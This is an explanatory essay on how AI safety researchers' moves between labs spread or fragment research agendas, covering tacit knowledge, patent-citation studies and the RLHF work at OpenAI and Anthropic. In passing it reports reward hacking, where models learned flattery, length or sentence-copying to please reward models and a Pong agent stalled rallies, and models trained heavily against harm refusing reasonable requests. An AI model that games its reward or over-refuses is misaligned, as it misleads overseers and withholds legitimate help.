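# How the movement of safety researchers between AI labs spreads or fragments research agendas

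## How research knowledge moves between AI companies

AI safety research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, and how to find out when they do not. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, partly because outsiders can rarely retrain those models or look inside them. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates DeepMind to 2010, OpenAI to 2015 and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded, to 2021. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its other AI research group, in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Smaller organizations, such as the British government's AI Security Institute and the American nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, study or test models without selling them.

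Researchers move among these organisations a good deal, and four areas of their work come up again and again.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

In RLHF, people can only reward what they can judge. Scalable oversight researchers start from this weakness and look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided, for instance by showing a human one model's criticism of another's work.

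Interpretability researchers explain a model's behaviour by studying the numbers that pass between its layers as it computes an answer. They might find a pattern in those numbers that seems to represent a concept, suppress it, and see whether the model's answers change.

Chain-of-thought monitorability is the extent to which the reasoning a model writes before it answers reveals what the model is about to do. Researchers measure it and study which kinds of training reduce it.

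A research agenda is a set of questions that a group pursues over several papers, with preferred methods and tests of success. When members of the group change employers, the papers stay available to everyone, but whether the agenda survives depends on how much of it was in the papers.

### What papers carry and what people carry

Codified knowledge is written down in papers, code or data, so others can use it without the author's help. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn by working together and find hard to write down. Collins and Evans say in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that scientists can gain tacit knowledge only through social interaction.

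Papers convey only part of what researchers know about RLHF. A paper can report the training objective, the number of comparisons that people made and the size of the penalty that limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. But in a well-known failure of training against a reward model, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, because the model has picked up habits that the reward model overrates, such as length or flattery. Someone who has seen this happen in many runs will suspect it early, after reading a few dozen answers, and have a sense of whether to raise the penalty, collect new comparisons or abandon the run. Very little of that judgement reaches the paper. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, on the departures of June 2026, says that sought-after researchers bring similar things with them, including judgement about which ideas to pursue,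 experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to recruit other scientists.

The classic evidence comes from physics. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, after two years of military classification. The sociologist Harry Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and of the North American laboratories that had helped them. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. They learned from laboratories that already had one, mostly through visits and telephone calls. In four of the twelve transfers he mapped, someone spent a longer period at the source laboratory.

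Collins described one of the missing details decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short, or its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) would stop the laser from working. People who had seen a working model built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram, which was correct but didn't show distances, put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the wire came out too long.

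The people who had built lasers did not always know which details mattered either. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One recipient found the machining impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser. If AI research is similar, a manager who knows a team's results may bring much less know-how to a new employer than the person who ran the experiments would.

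Collins thought the laser was an unusually good example for his point, because the field was new and the skill lay in visible apparatus. Tacit knowledge can also become codified over time. By 1974 one article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, although a laboratory that set out to follow it still telephoned its authors first. This process can be slow. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, partly blamed missing tacit knowledge for the twenty years that passed before Western scientists repeated a Russian measurement on sapphire. Software should be easier to transfer, because a copy of a program runs as the original did, but frontier companies keep most of their training code private and do not invite rivals in to watch. Two thirds of the transfers Collins studied needed no long stay by anyone. Competing AI companies have mostly closed off such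 transfers, so more of the knowledge that moves between them moves through hiring.

The organisation a worker leaves also matters. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, traced AI workers' job changes in the United States and concluded that "flat and lean" organisations produce generalists who transfer richer knowledge.

### Spread, relocation, fragmentation and loss

The origin lab is the organisation a researcher leaves, and the destination lab is the one the researcher joins. Suppose a researcher at Lab A leads work on models that find errors in other models' code. Her team plants bugs in programs and judges the agenda's success by how many of them human reviewers catch with a model's help. She then moves to Lab B.

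Suppose a safety researcher who runs experiments on planted bugs moves from Lab A to Lab B. If her old colleagues continue the work and she builds a similar team at Lab B, both labs may report results. This is *spread*, where the origin lab and the destination lab both work on the agenda. If Lab A instead puts her old colleagues on other projects while she resumes the experiments at Lab B, this is *relocation*, where the agenda stops at the origin lab and continues at the destination lab.

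Now suppose both labs continue the work, but her new team decides that planted bugs are too unlike real ones and starts scoring reviewers on whether they reach the right verdict about a whole program. After two years, neither lab can tell whether the other's method beats its own, and neither uses the other's results. This is *fragmentation*, in which several labs continue the agenda but their methods, tests or conclusions no longer build on one another. Finally, suppose Lab B had hired her to improve a coding product instead, and Lab A also disbanded her old team. The outcome would be *loss*, in which no lab visibly continues the agenda.

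Fragmentation is the hardest of these outcomes to recognise because researchers may not agree on what counts as success. When Collins studied TEA lasers, everyone knew when a transfer had succeeded, because a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. When he studied early gravitational-wave detectors, he could not tell which of them worked because, as he told Physics Today, the scientists were arguing about exactly that. Safety research looks more like the detector case. For example, nobody has an agreed test for whether a model's written reasoning is honest, so two groups can drift apart without either making a mistake. The drift need not be bad, since a second test sometimes exposes an error that a shared one would have hidden. The labels also depend on when one looks, because a move can look like relocation after one year and loss after three.

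### What outsiders can see

Author lists are the plainest record of a researcher's move between labs, since they show when someone worked at each lab and with whom. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps the field by shared authorship rather than citations, on the grounds that writing a paper together is the most direct sign of full engagement with a co-author's agenda. But author lists can mislead, because an agenda can shrink at a lab even when its researchers stay. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 13 of the 29 people named on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left the company. It also cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other projects within a year.

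Companies and teams also publish agendas, which show what they intend to do and sometimes what they have dropped. Citations are more plentiful but weaker evidence, because people cite work they have not used and fail to cite work they have. When Collins searched for articles citing the original laser papers, he found only one of his seven British laboratories. Shared code is better evidence, since a group that builds on another's software or test data has had to get it working. Company policies are another kind of evidence, and the most important are safety frameworks, in which a company links measured dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it will then require. Similar wording in two frameworks may mean that someone brought the idea from one company to the other, or that both companies listened to the same regulators and advisers.

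Two obstacles stand between any of these traces and a conclusion about what a move did.

People move to labs that already want their work, which makes it hard to tell whether their arrival changes a lab's research. Axios reports that top researchers weigh, among other things, whether a company's leaders will use their power in line with the researchers' own beliefs. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2024 after criticising OpenAI for favouring "shiny products" over safety. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats his move as part of a pattern in which OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers go to Anthropic. If Anthropic then publishes more on scalable oversight, the new arrivals may be the cause. But Anthropic may have hired them because it had already decided to expand that work,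 or stronger models may have made the problem pressing at every lab at once.

Economists who track inventors through patents and citations have the same difficulty. One of their tools is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Suppose a lab published two papers a year on a subject before it hired a specialist and six a year afterwards, while a similar lab that hired nobody went from two to five. The first lab's output rose by four and the second's by three, so the method attributes one extra paper a year to the hire. This assumes that the two labs would have changed by the same amount without the hire. Economists can check and debate that assumption when they have data on hundreds of firms. There are only a handful of frontier AI labs, and they all hire from one another, so a similar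 unaffected lab is very hard to find.

The other obstacle is that labs publish much of their work late or never. DeepMind, for example, reportedly holds some sensitive papers back for six months. If a lab stops publishing on a topic after a researcher leaves, outsiders may therefore think the lab has lost the work when it is continuing in private. They may also credit a well-known specialist with work that the lab began years before the hire, if its first paper on the topic comes out afterward. Job advertisements help a little, as Denain and Hutcheson (2026) argue in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, because companies that guard their strategies still have to say whom they want to hire.

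### How many people move

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement of movement in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, using about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They classed a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, and counted a move whenever someone left such a job for one at a different parent company. From these moves they built a network for each year from 2010 to 2022, covering publicly listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

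AI hiring became much more concentrated. The top tenth of firms made 55.8% of AI hires in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022, approaching their share of all other hires, which stayed near 83%. Past hiring also mattered slightly more in AI. By the study's estimates for the United States, a firm with twice another's past AI hires could expect about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with about 1.95 times for other workers.

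The firms at the centre nevertheless kept changing. Li and colleagues scored each firm by how many workers it drew from other high-scoring firms, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, 72.6% of the firms in the AI core were still in it a year later, compared with 90.5% of the core for other workers. The figures were 66.9% and 91.0% in Europe, and 32.0% and 79.8% in Southeast Asia. Some of this turnover is probably noise, since a few moves can push a firm with few AI hires into or out of the top tenth. Even so, firms seem to lose a leading position in AI hiring more easily than one in hiring generally.

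These numbers are only loosely relevant to safety research. They stop in 2022, before most of the growth of the frontier labs. They leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed then, and they treat all of Alphabet, Google's parent, as one employer, so a move between Google Brain and DeepMind does not count. They also cover AI workers in general, so JPMorgan Chase and Walmart are among the ten most central American firms. The study measured moves and company finances, but it did not measure whether workers brought knowledge with them.

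Figures on the frontier labs come from two businesses with a commercial interest in the subject. One is SignalFire, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and advertises its hiring data, drawn from LinkedIn profiles, as a help to the start-ups it funds. SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. The firm did not give the counts behind these ratios, and it conceded that a young company would naturally draw people from a larger, older one. SignalFire (2026) has no newer ratios between labs.

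Zeki Data also sells information about technical talent, which it advertises as the most accurate of its kind (Zeki Data, 2025). In August 2026 it used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Nolan reported from Zeki's analysis that, of those who had left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

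| Company | People joining for each one leaving (Zeki Data, reported by Nolan) | Share of hires still there after two years (SignalFire, May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |

DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023. The two columns rank DeepMind very differently, at least partly because of differences in growth. A company that is hiring fast will have many arrivals for each departure regardless of how content its staff are, and Zeki puts the yearly growth of Anthropic's research and engineering staff at 152%, against 27% for DeepMind. The compilers' figures also differ slightly. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reports SignalFire's count of two engineers joining Meta for each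 one leaving. Zeki's count is three, though the periods and job categories differ.

Anthropic has probably gained the most technical staff, as both sources suggest, but neither source counts safety researchers separately. Zeki also leaves out managers and executives, so its count may miss some people who led safety teams.

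## What organisations gain when they hire a scientist

Counts of arrivals and departures don't show whether a company learns from the people it hires. Economists have mostly studied this through patents, because a patent lists earlier inventions it builds on. If a company hires an inventor and its new patents then cite her old ones more often, the company is probably making more use of her ideas.

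### Measuring the gain

Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, followed inventors who changed firms. They took US patents from 1981 to 1990 that named a single inventor and found 3,976 whose inventors later had patents belonging to a different firm. For each patent, they counted how often the firm that eventually hired the inventor cited it in each of the twelve years after the application. The inventors had finished these patents before they moved, so the new employer could use them more but could not have improved them.

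Before hiring a scientist, a firm cited each of that person's earlier patents an average of 0.0140 times a year. After the hire, the average rose to 0.0396. These figures are small because they count citations from one firm to one patent. At these rates, a firm that hired someone with a hundred earlier patents would go from citing them once or twice a year to about four times.

Some of that rise might have happened without the hire, for instance if the firm was expanding in the recruit's field. Singh and Agrawal therefore paired each patent with a control patent from the same year and technology class. The control also had a single inventor, who worked at another firm and did not change employers in the next twelve years. They avoided controls from the recruit's old firm, because she might bring knowledge of her colleagues' patents too. Then they counted how often the hiring firm cited the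 controls.

| Citations a year from the hiring firm to each patent | Before the move | After the move | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | +0.0256 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | +0.0010 |
| Gap between them | 0.0089 | 0.0335 | +0.0246 |

The recruits gained 0.0256 citations a year, while the controls gained 0.0010 without a hire, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the move's effect is 0.0246 citations a year.

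After the move, the gap between the two figures (0.0396 and 0.0061) is 0.0335, but more than a quarter of it existed before the inventor arrived, because firms tend to hire people whose work they already use. Without the "before" column, one would credit the hire with the whole gap. People who move are also unusual in other ways. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of IBM, found that the quality of inventors' work affected the chance that another firm would hire them away.

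Singh and Agrawal's headline figure is an increase of 202%, a little more than the 176% implied by the table (0.0246 divided by 0.0140). Inventors moved at different times, so the table's simple averages mix young patents with old ones. Their regression compared each patent with its own earlier record and adjusted for its age and the calendar year. This raised the estimated gain to 0.0283 citations a year, which is 202% of 0.0140 and means that the firm cited the patents about three times as often as before. In the journal version, Singh and Agrawal (2011) put the increase at about 219%.

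In the two years before the move, hiring firms had begun to cite the recruits' patents more, relative to the controls, which suggested that the two groups were not similar enough. Singh and Agrawal therefore used a stricter match. The new controls also had to resemble the recruits' patents in citations before the move, both in total and from the hiring firm, and their inventors had to have similar experience. Only 2,543 of the 3,976 patents had such a match. In this smaller sample, both groups started at 0.0022 citations a year, the early rise disappeared, and the gain was 0.0296, close to the first estimate.

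However, the stricter match tended to drop the patents that the hiring firm had already been citing most. Those cases are the most like AI safety, where a lab often knows a researcher's papers well before it makes an offer. Matching also could not rule out that a firm turned to a new subject and hired an expert in it at the same time, so Singh and Agrawal preferred to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of a recruit's ideas rather than causes it.

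### Who uses the recruit's ideas

For research agendas, who produces the gain matters more than its total size. Singh and Agrawal split the citations in the stricter sample by who had made them. When they left out the recruit's own new patents, 54% of the gain remained, so almost half of it came from the recruit reusing her own ideas. When they also left out people who had already shared a patent with her, the remaining 32% came from everyone else at the firm.

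The recruit's share of her new firm's citations to her earlier patents shrank very slowly, although it had been expected to shrink quickly as her colleagues learned from her. Eight years after the move, she still made more than a third of those citations.

If a safety researcher joins a lab and the lab begins to publish in her line of work, much of the new output may be her own. Her colleagues may not have learned to carry on the agenda, so the lab could lose it when she leaves. This is a real risk because many new hires leave the frontier labs within two years.

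The recruit's share may overstate how little her colleagues learn. Singh and Agrawal counted a new patent as the recruit's own if she was on the team, even if several new colleagues worked on it and picked up her methods. They also could not follow recruits who stopped patenting, some of whom may have become managers who spent their time teaching others, a fairly common path for senior safety researchers too. Patents with a single inventor are also an odd place to look for shared knowledge. A typical paper from a frontier lab has many authors, several of whom could carry on the work.

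### Origin and destination

Singh and Agrawal counted citations only from the hiring firm, so their results cannot show whether a researcher's ideas spread or simply moved to the new firm. Telling these apart would also require data from the firm the researcher left.

In *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012) studied both the institutions that scientists left and the ones they joined. They compiled career histories for 9,483 elite life scientists at American universities and similar institutions, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 2,894 moved to an institution at least fifty miles away between 1975 and 2004. Azoulay and colleagues then tracked what happened to the papers and patents these scientists had produced before moving.

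They paired each mover's paper with one by a scientist who had not moved. Both papers had appeared in the same journal in the same year, had a similar number of authors, and had gathered citations at a similar pace until the year before the move. About a quarter of the movers' papers (10,249) had a good enough match. They matched patents in much the same way. They also removed all self-citations, so any gain at the destination must come from people other than the scientist, which makes the study a useful complement to Singh and Agrawal's.

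"Origin" and "destination" mean everything within 25 miles of the scientist's institution, including neighbouring universities and companies. For scientists who stayed, the destination was a distant place picked at random from movers' destinations. The table shows the change in yearly citations to each earlier paper or patent after the move, relative to its match.

| Type of citation | At the origin | At the destination |
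|---|---|---|
| Papers citing papers | +0.026 (indistinguishable from zero) | +0.069 |
| Patents citing papers | −0.026 | +0.007 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Patents citing patents | −0.121 | +0.041 |

Other scientists at the origin cited the papers as often as before, and those at the destination cited them more, by about one extra citation a year for every fourteen or fifteen papers, which looks like spread. The pattern for patents is closer to relocation. Citations at the origin fell by 0.121 a year per patent, and the loss showed no sign of easing a decade later. That is a large drop, because the average patent had received only 0.37 citations there in all the years up to the move.

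Azoulay and colleagues think the contrast comes from who is citing. Companies made 83% of patent-to-patent citations but under 4% of paper-to-paper citations. Academics may be able to work from a paper alone, while companies need to talk to the scientist before turning a result into a product.

The evidence for this is suggestive rather than strong. At the origin, citations to the patents had started to fall almost four years before the scientist left, although the early decline was small and uncertain. Perhaps some scientists left because local companies had lost interest in their work. At the destination, the movers' papers already had more citations before the move (0.62 each, against 0.36 for the papers of scientists who stayed), and the gap had begun to widen two years before the move. It widened faster after the move, which suggests that the scientist's presence helped. The gain was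 also clearer for papers on which the mover was first or last author (the positions that usually go to whoever did or led the work) than for papers on which the mover was a middle author.

Azoulay and colleagues found that when a scientist moved, citations at the destination rose by 0.164 a year for papers from 1995 onwards, compared with 0.046 for older ones. They advised caution because much else changed over the same period, but there is no sign here that easy access to papers online has made a scientist's presence less important.

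It is unclear which of these patterns an AI lab would follow. A frontier lab is a company, but its safety researchers read and write papers much as academics do. The study does not resolve this because it excluded scientists who moved from universities to industry. It would also have missed a move from OpenAI to Anthropic, since both are in San Francisco. Continued citation at the lab a researcher left is weak evidence that their agenda survives there, since people can cite a former colleague's work for years without running another experiment in the area.

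An organisation can still gain knowledge when an employee leaves for another. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, found that semiconductor firms that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the firms those employees joined, probably because former colleagues stay in touch or at least follow each other's work.

### When hiring transfers knowledge

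Firms learn much more from some hires than from others. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied the patents of engineers who left American firms for firms in other countries. Knowledge was more likely to move with an engineer when the new employer depended less on its own past work, and when the engineer's expertise differed greatly from the firm's or the engineer worked outside its core technologies.

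Safety researchers tend to join labs that already want their work. If Song and colleagues' result holds for AI, the destination lab learns least from these moves. It gains another capable person, but it may learn more from a specialist who comes to start a new team. Patent data can't show whether a newcomer working outside the lab's core business can hold on to staff and computing power.

A recruit's previous employer may matter as much as the new one. *AI Spillover is Different* found that American companies gained little or nothing from hiring AI workers from AI-heavy firms unless those firms also had few layers of management or ran many quick experiments. But the study measured sales, and a company can sell more without taking up any of its recruits' research questions.

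### What citations miss

The patent studies all rely on citations, which capture little tacit knowledge. They would miss almost everything contributed by a recruit who was valuable mainly for her judgement, so they probably understate what a lab gains from experienced people.

Citations can also overstate the flow of knowledge. Patent examiners add many citations that the inventors never thought of, and Azoulay and colleagues cite survey evidence that only about half of citations between patents reflect any flow of knowledge. Much of this noise averages out in a comparison of thousands of patents, but not in a single case, and the moves between frontier labs are mostly single cases.

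### What AI researchers publish after moving

Two 2026 studies directly measure the output of AI researchers, but both cover moves from universities to companies, not between companies.

*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) linked the papers of about 150,000 computer scientists to their online job histories. It compared those who joined Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM with those who took tenure-track posts (junior professorships that can become permanent). Five years after the move, the company recruits' publications had fallen by about 57% relative to the academics'. Their AI papers fell by 46% and their papers in other areas of computer science by 65%.

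These researchers' publication rates were rising rapidly just before they joined the companies, which makes the fall hard to interpret. If they had worked unusually hard to attract an offer, they would probably have slowed down anywhere, and the estimate overstates the effect of joining. The estimate is too small if their output would otherwise have kept rising. There is good evidence that papers attract offers. Miserocchi and colleagues compared authors whose first submission to a leading AI conference was accepted with similar authors whose papers received similar reviews but were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by 3 percentage points after a year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that.

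Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, used US Census Bureau employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers. Those who left universities for good later published 65% fewer papers a year and obtained 530% more patents than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. The study counts every employer outside higher education as industry, so most of these people did not join anything like a frontier lab. The rise in patents also starts from a low base, as the share of researchers who patented at all rose by only 6 percentage points.

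The switch from papers to patents suggests that many of these researchers kept working on new ideas but published less of the work as papers. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the six companies produced more highly cited AI papers than before, while their highly cited work in other areas declined. The companies seem to have kept, and perhaps improved, the research closest to their business.

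A researcher who moves between two AI companies has already been through this change once, so there is no reason to expect a second fall of the same size. Her published output could still rise or fall sharply if one company lets its staff publish more than the other. Comparing her output with that of her new colleagues in other fields would help show whether her research has really changed. If they also publish little, the company's publication policy is the more likely explanation.

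## The OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic

In December 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, told a staff meeting that he was leaving. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure on 29 December and added that "a handful" of colleagues were planning a new project with him. They included Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper; Jack Clark, who ran the policy team; Chris Olah, who led interpretability research; and Amodei's sister Daniela, who oversaw safety and policy. Paul Christiano, who led much of OpenAI's research on human feedback, left a month later but set up his own nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. The group announced Anthropic in May 2021. By the end of that year several more people from OpenAI had joined, among them the philosopher Amanda Askell.

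OpenAI gave a mild reason for the split in its announcement, saying that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". In the same post, it put Mira Murati in charge of research, products and partnerships, and called safety a key part of the role. OpenAI was therefore tying safety more closely to its products just as some of its researchers left to work further from them. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was not the reason, and that it is more productive to build your own vision than to argue with someone else's. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that the founders left over safety, but also after competing for power and credit.

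These reasons can all be true. But if the founders left over safety, they were building a lab to support their work, so the growth of that work at Anthropic is only weak evidence that their know-how was the reason.

### How RLHF works

RLHF is a good research agenda for testing what the founders took with them. Amodei had helped develop it, and after the split both companies used it and published enough detail to compare.

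The method starts by comparing answers because reviewers often agree about which of two answers is better, even when they would disagree about whether one deserves six or seven out of ten.

The reward model is usually a language model altered so that it outputs a single score, s, for each answer. Researchers assume that the chance of a reviewer preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

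chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A one-point lead for A raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the reviewers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

Reinforcement learning comes last, when an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To keep it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes, researchers subtract the penalty for drifting away from the original model, and maximise

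s − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained model and the original model give that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points.

### The work before the split

OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version of the method together. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and Brown published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with three DeepMind researchers, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify in code.

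The paper also reported that when the researchers trained the reward model only on comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to keep the rally going without trying to score. To prevent this, people had to keep comparing new behaviour as the agent changed.

Two years later OpenAI applied the method to language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had eight authors, including Daniel Ziegler, Christiano, Brown and Amodei. They used 60,000 comparisons to train a version of GPT-2 to summarise articles and Reddit posts. Reviewers liked the summaries, but the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, probably because hurried reviewers could quickly see that these were accurate. In another run, a coding mistake flipped the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write the most obscene text it could while the team slept.

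In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and eight colleagues at OpenAI supervised their reviewers much more closely for *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. They collected and published about 65,000 comparisons. Reviewers preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) over human-written summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, which OpenAI had trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

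These papers contain a fair amount of knowledge that is normally tacit. A newcomer could learn from them to keep collecting comparisons, check what reviewers were really rewarding, and stop training before the model exploited its reward model.

### The two labs after the split

The 2020 paper had nine authors, and only Amodei left to found Anthropic. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe stayed at OpenAI and worked on its next big RLHF project, InstructGPT, which the company described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* in March 2022. Leike also co-wrote that paper. He had come from DeepMind as the founders were leaving, and he later joined Anthropic himself. OpenAI therefore kept most of the people with the latest hands-on experience of the method.

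Anthropic's first paper on the subject, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, came out in December 2021 with Askell as first author. It proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. It also compared ways of teaching a model what people prefer, though not yet with reinforcement learning, and found that training on ranked answers often worked much better than training on good answers alone. One of its test sets was OpenAI's published collection of summary comparisons.

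*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* followed in April 2022 and described the full method. Its first author, Yuntao Bai, had come from theoretical physics.

| | InstructGPT (OpenAI, March 2022) | Bai and colleagues (Anthropic, April 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 20 | 31 |
| Authors of the three earlier papers | Christiano, Leike, Lowe, Ouyang, Wu | Amodei, Brown |
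| Aim | Follow users' instructions | Be helpful, and refuse to do harm |
| Requests | Mostly from OpenAI's customers | Open-ended chats, some meant to provoke harmful answers |
| Human judgements | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers to each of about 33,000 requests | About 160,000 comparisons of two answers |
| Starting point | GPT-3, after training on about 13,000 example requests and answers | A model trained to act as if it had just read a set of model conversations |
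| Largest reward model | 6 billion parameters | 52 billion parameters |

InstructGPT's best-known result was that reviewers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the full-sized version to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers' choices between models to calculate Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, so the two sets of headline figures can't be compared directly.

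The papers nevertheless build on each other. The InstructGPT paper describes its aim in Anthropic's words, "helpful, honest and harmless", and credits Askell's paper for them. Askell is also an author of the InstructGPT paper, which notes that she did the work while at OpenAI. Bai and colleagues wrote that their method differed from InstructGPT's mainly because it included training against harm. They found that people could easily get harmful answers from a model trained only to be helpful, but that putting too much weight on avoiding harm made the model evasive and led it to refuse reasonable requests.

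The agenda spread in this case, as both labs worked on it and each used the other's results. The split may even have helped, since the two teams applied the same method to different problems. OpenAI found that its training made the model worse at some standard tests, and reduced this loss by mixing in ordinary text from the model's original training. Anthropic saw the same loss in its small models but not in its large ones.

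### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, published by Anthropic in December 2022, Bai and 50 colleagues replaced human judgements about which answer was less harmful with a model's judgements, guided by a short list of written principles called a constitution. Human reviewers had spent many hours reading vile text to label it, and their labels did not include the reasons one answer was better.

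In the method's first stage, a model answers a request designed to provoke harm. The researchers then show it one of 16 principles, picked at random, and ask it to criticise and rewrite its answer. They train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each request, and a model judges which better fits a principle. The researchers train the reward model on those judgements, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before. Anthropic used about 183,000 comparisons by models for harmlessness, and still used about 135,000 comparisons by people for helpfulness.

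Crowdworkers rated the resulting models less harmful than similarly helpful models trained only on human labels. The new models were also less evasive and tended to explain why they refused a request.

In 2024 OpenAI published *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, which describes a method that, like Anthropic's Constitutional AI, has a model grade answers against written rules. Constitutional AI could have led to fragmentation, with one company relying on written principles and the other on human reviewers, but so far it has not. The paper discusses Anthropic's method and argues that broad principles leave the grading model too much discretion, so OpenAI broke its rules into small yes-or-no questions. The companies disagree about how specific the rules should be, but they can still follow and test each other's work.

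### What would have spread anyway

The RLHF papers were public, and OpenAI had released code and data with them. Meta used the method for its Llama 2 models in July 2023, although none of Anthropic's founders had joined the company. Meta trained its reward models on 1.4 million of its own comparisons, about 166,000 that Anthropic had published, and 177,000 comparisons of summaries from OpenAI.

Anthropic's paper came fifteen months before Meta's. That gap is a very rough estimate of how much sooner Anthropic published because of the people it had hired. It is probably an overestimate, because Meta may have had other priorities until ChatGPT became popular. DeepMind, which published a model trained with human preferences in March 2022, is no better as a comparison, because it had helped invent the method and had since hired Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper.

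The founders' scarcer knowledge was probably how to train very large models. Brown, Amodei and several others had built GPT-3, and few people outside OpenAI had trained a model of that size. Anthropic needed a large model of its own before it could do any of this research. Since the safety method was mostly written down already, the skill that people had to bring with them was mostly in making models more capable. This is an inference from author lists, which give little evidence of who solved which problem, but it matters for the argument about whether safety researchers should gather at Anthropic.

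### The case for gathering at one company

Many people who worry about AI risk think that Anthropic is the best place to work on it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some company will build extremely powerful AI, whatever the most careful researchers do.
2. A company with leading models can do safety work that outsiders can't, and other companies and governments will take more notice of it.
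3. A company whose staff take the risks seriously is more likely to do this work and to accept what it costs.
4. Safety researchers achieve more there, among colleagues with the same concerns, than they would if they spread out.
5. These gains are larger than the harm the company does by adding to the competition.

One of the most careful public discussions of this argument is *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, acted on the argument after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds AI safety work. He explained his decision to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, a descendant of the 2022 constitution. The work suited a philosopher's skills, and the job offered a close look at how companies build AI.

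Carlsmith thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it. A frontier company can study the most advanced models and publish what it finds, set an example by testing them for danger, and support regulation with unusual credibility. But Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing such things when they would cripple its business. A world without Anthropic is also hard to imagine, because one has to guess what its staff would be doing instead.

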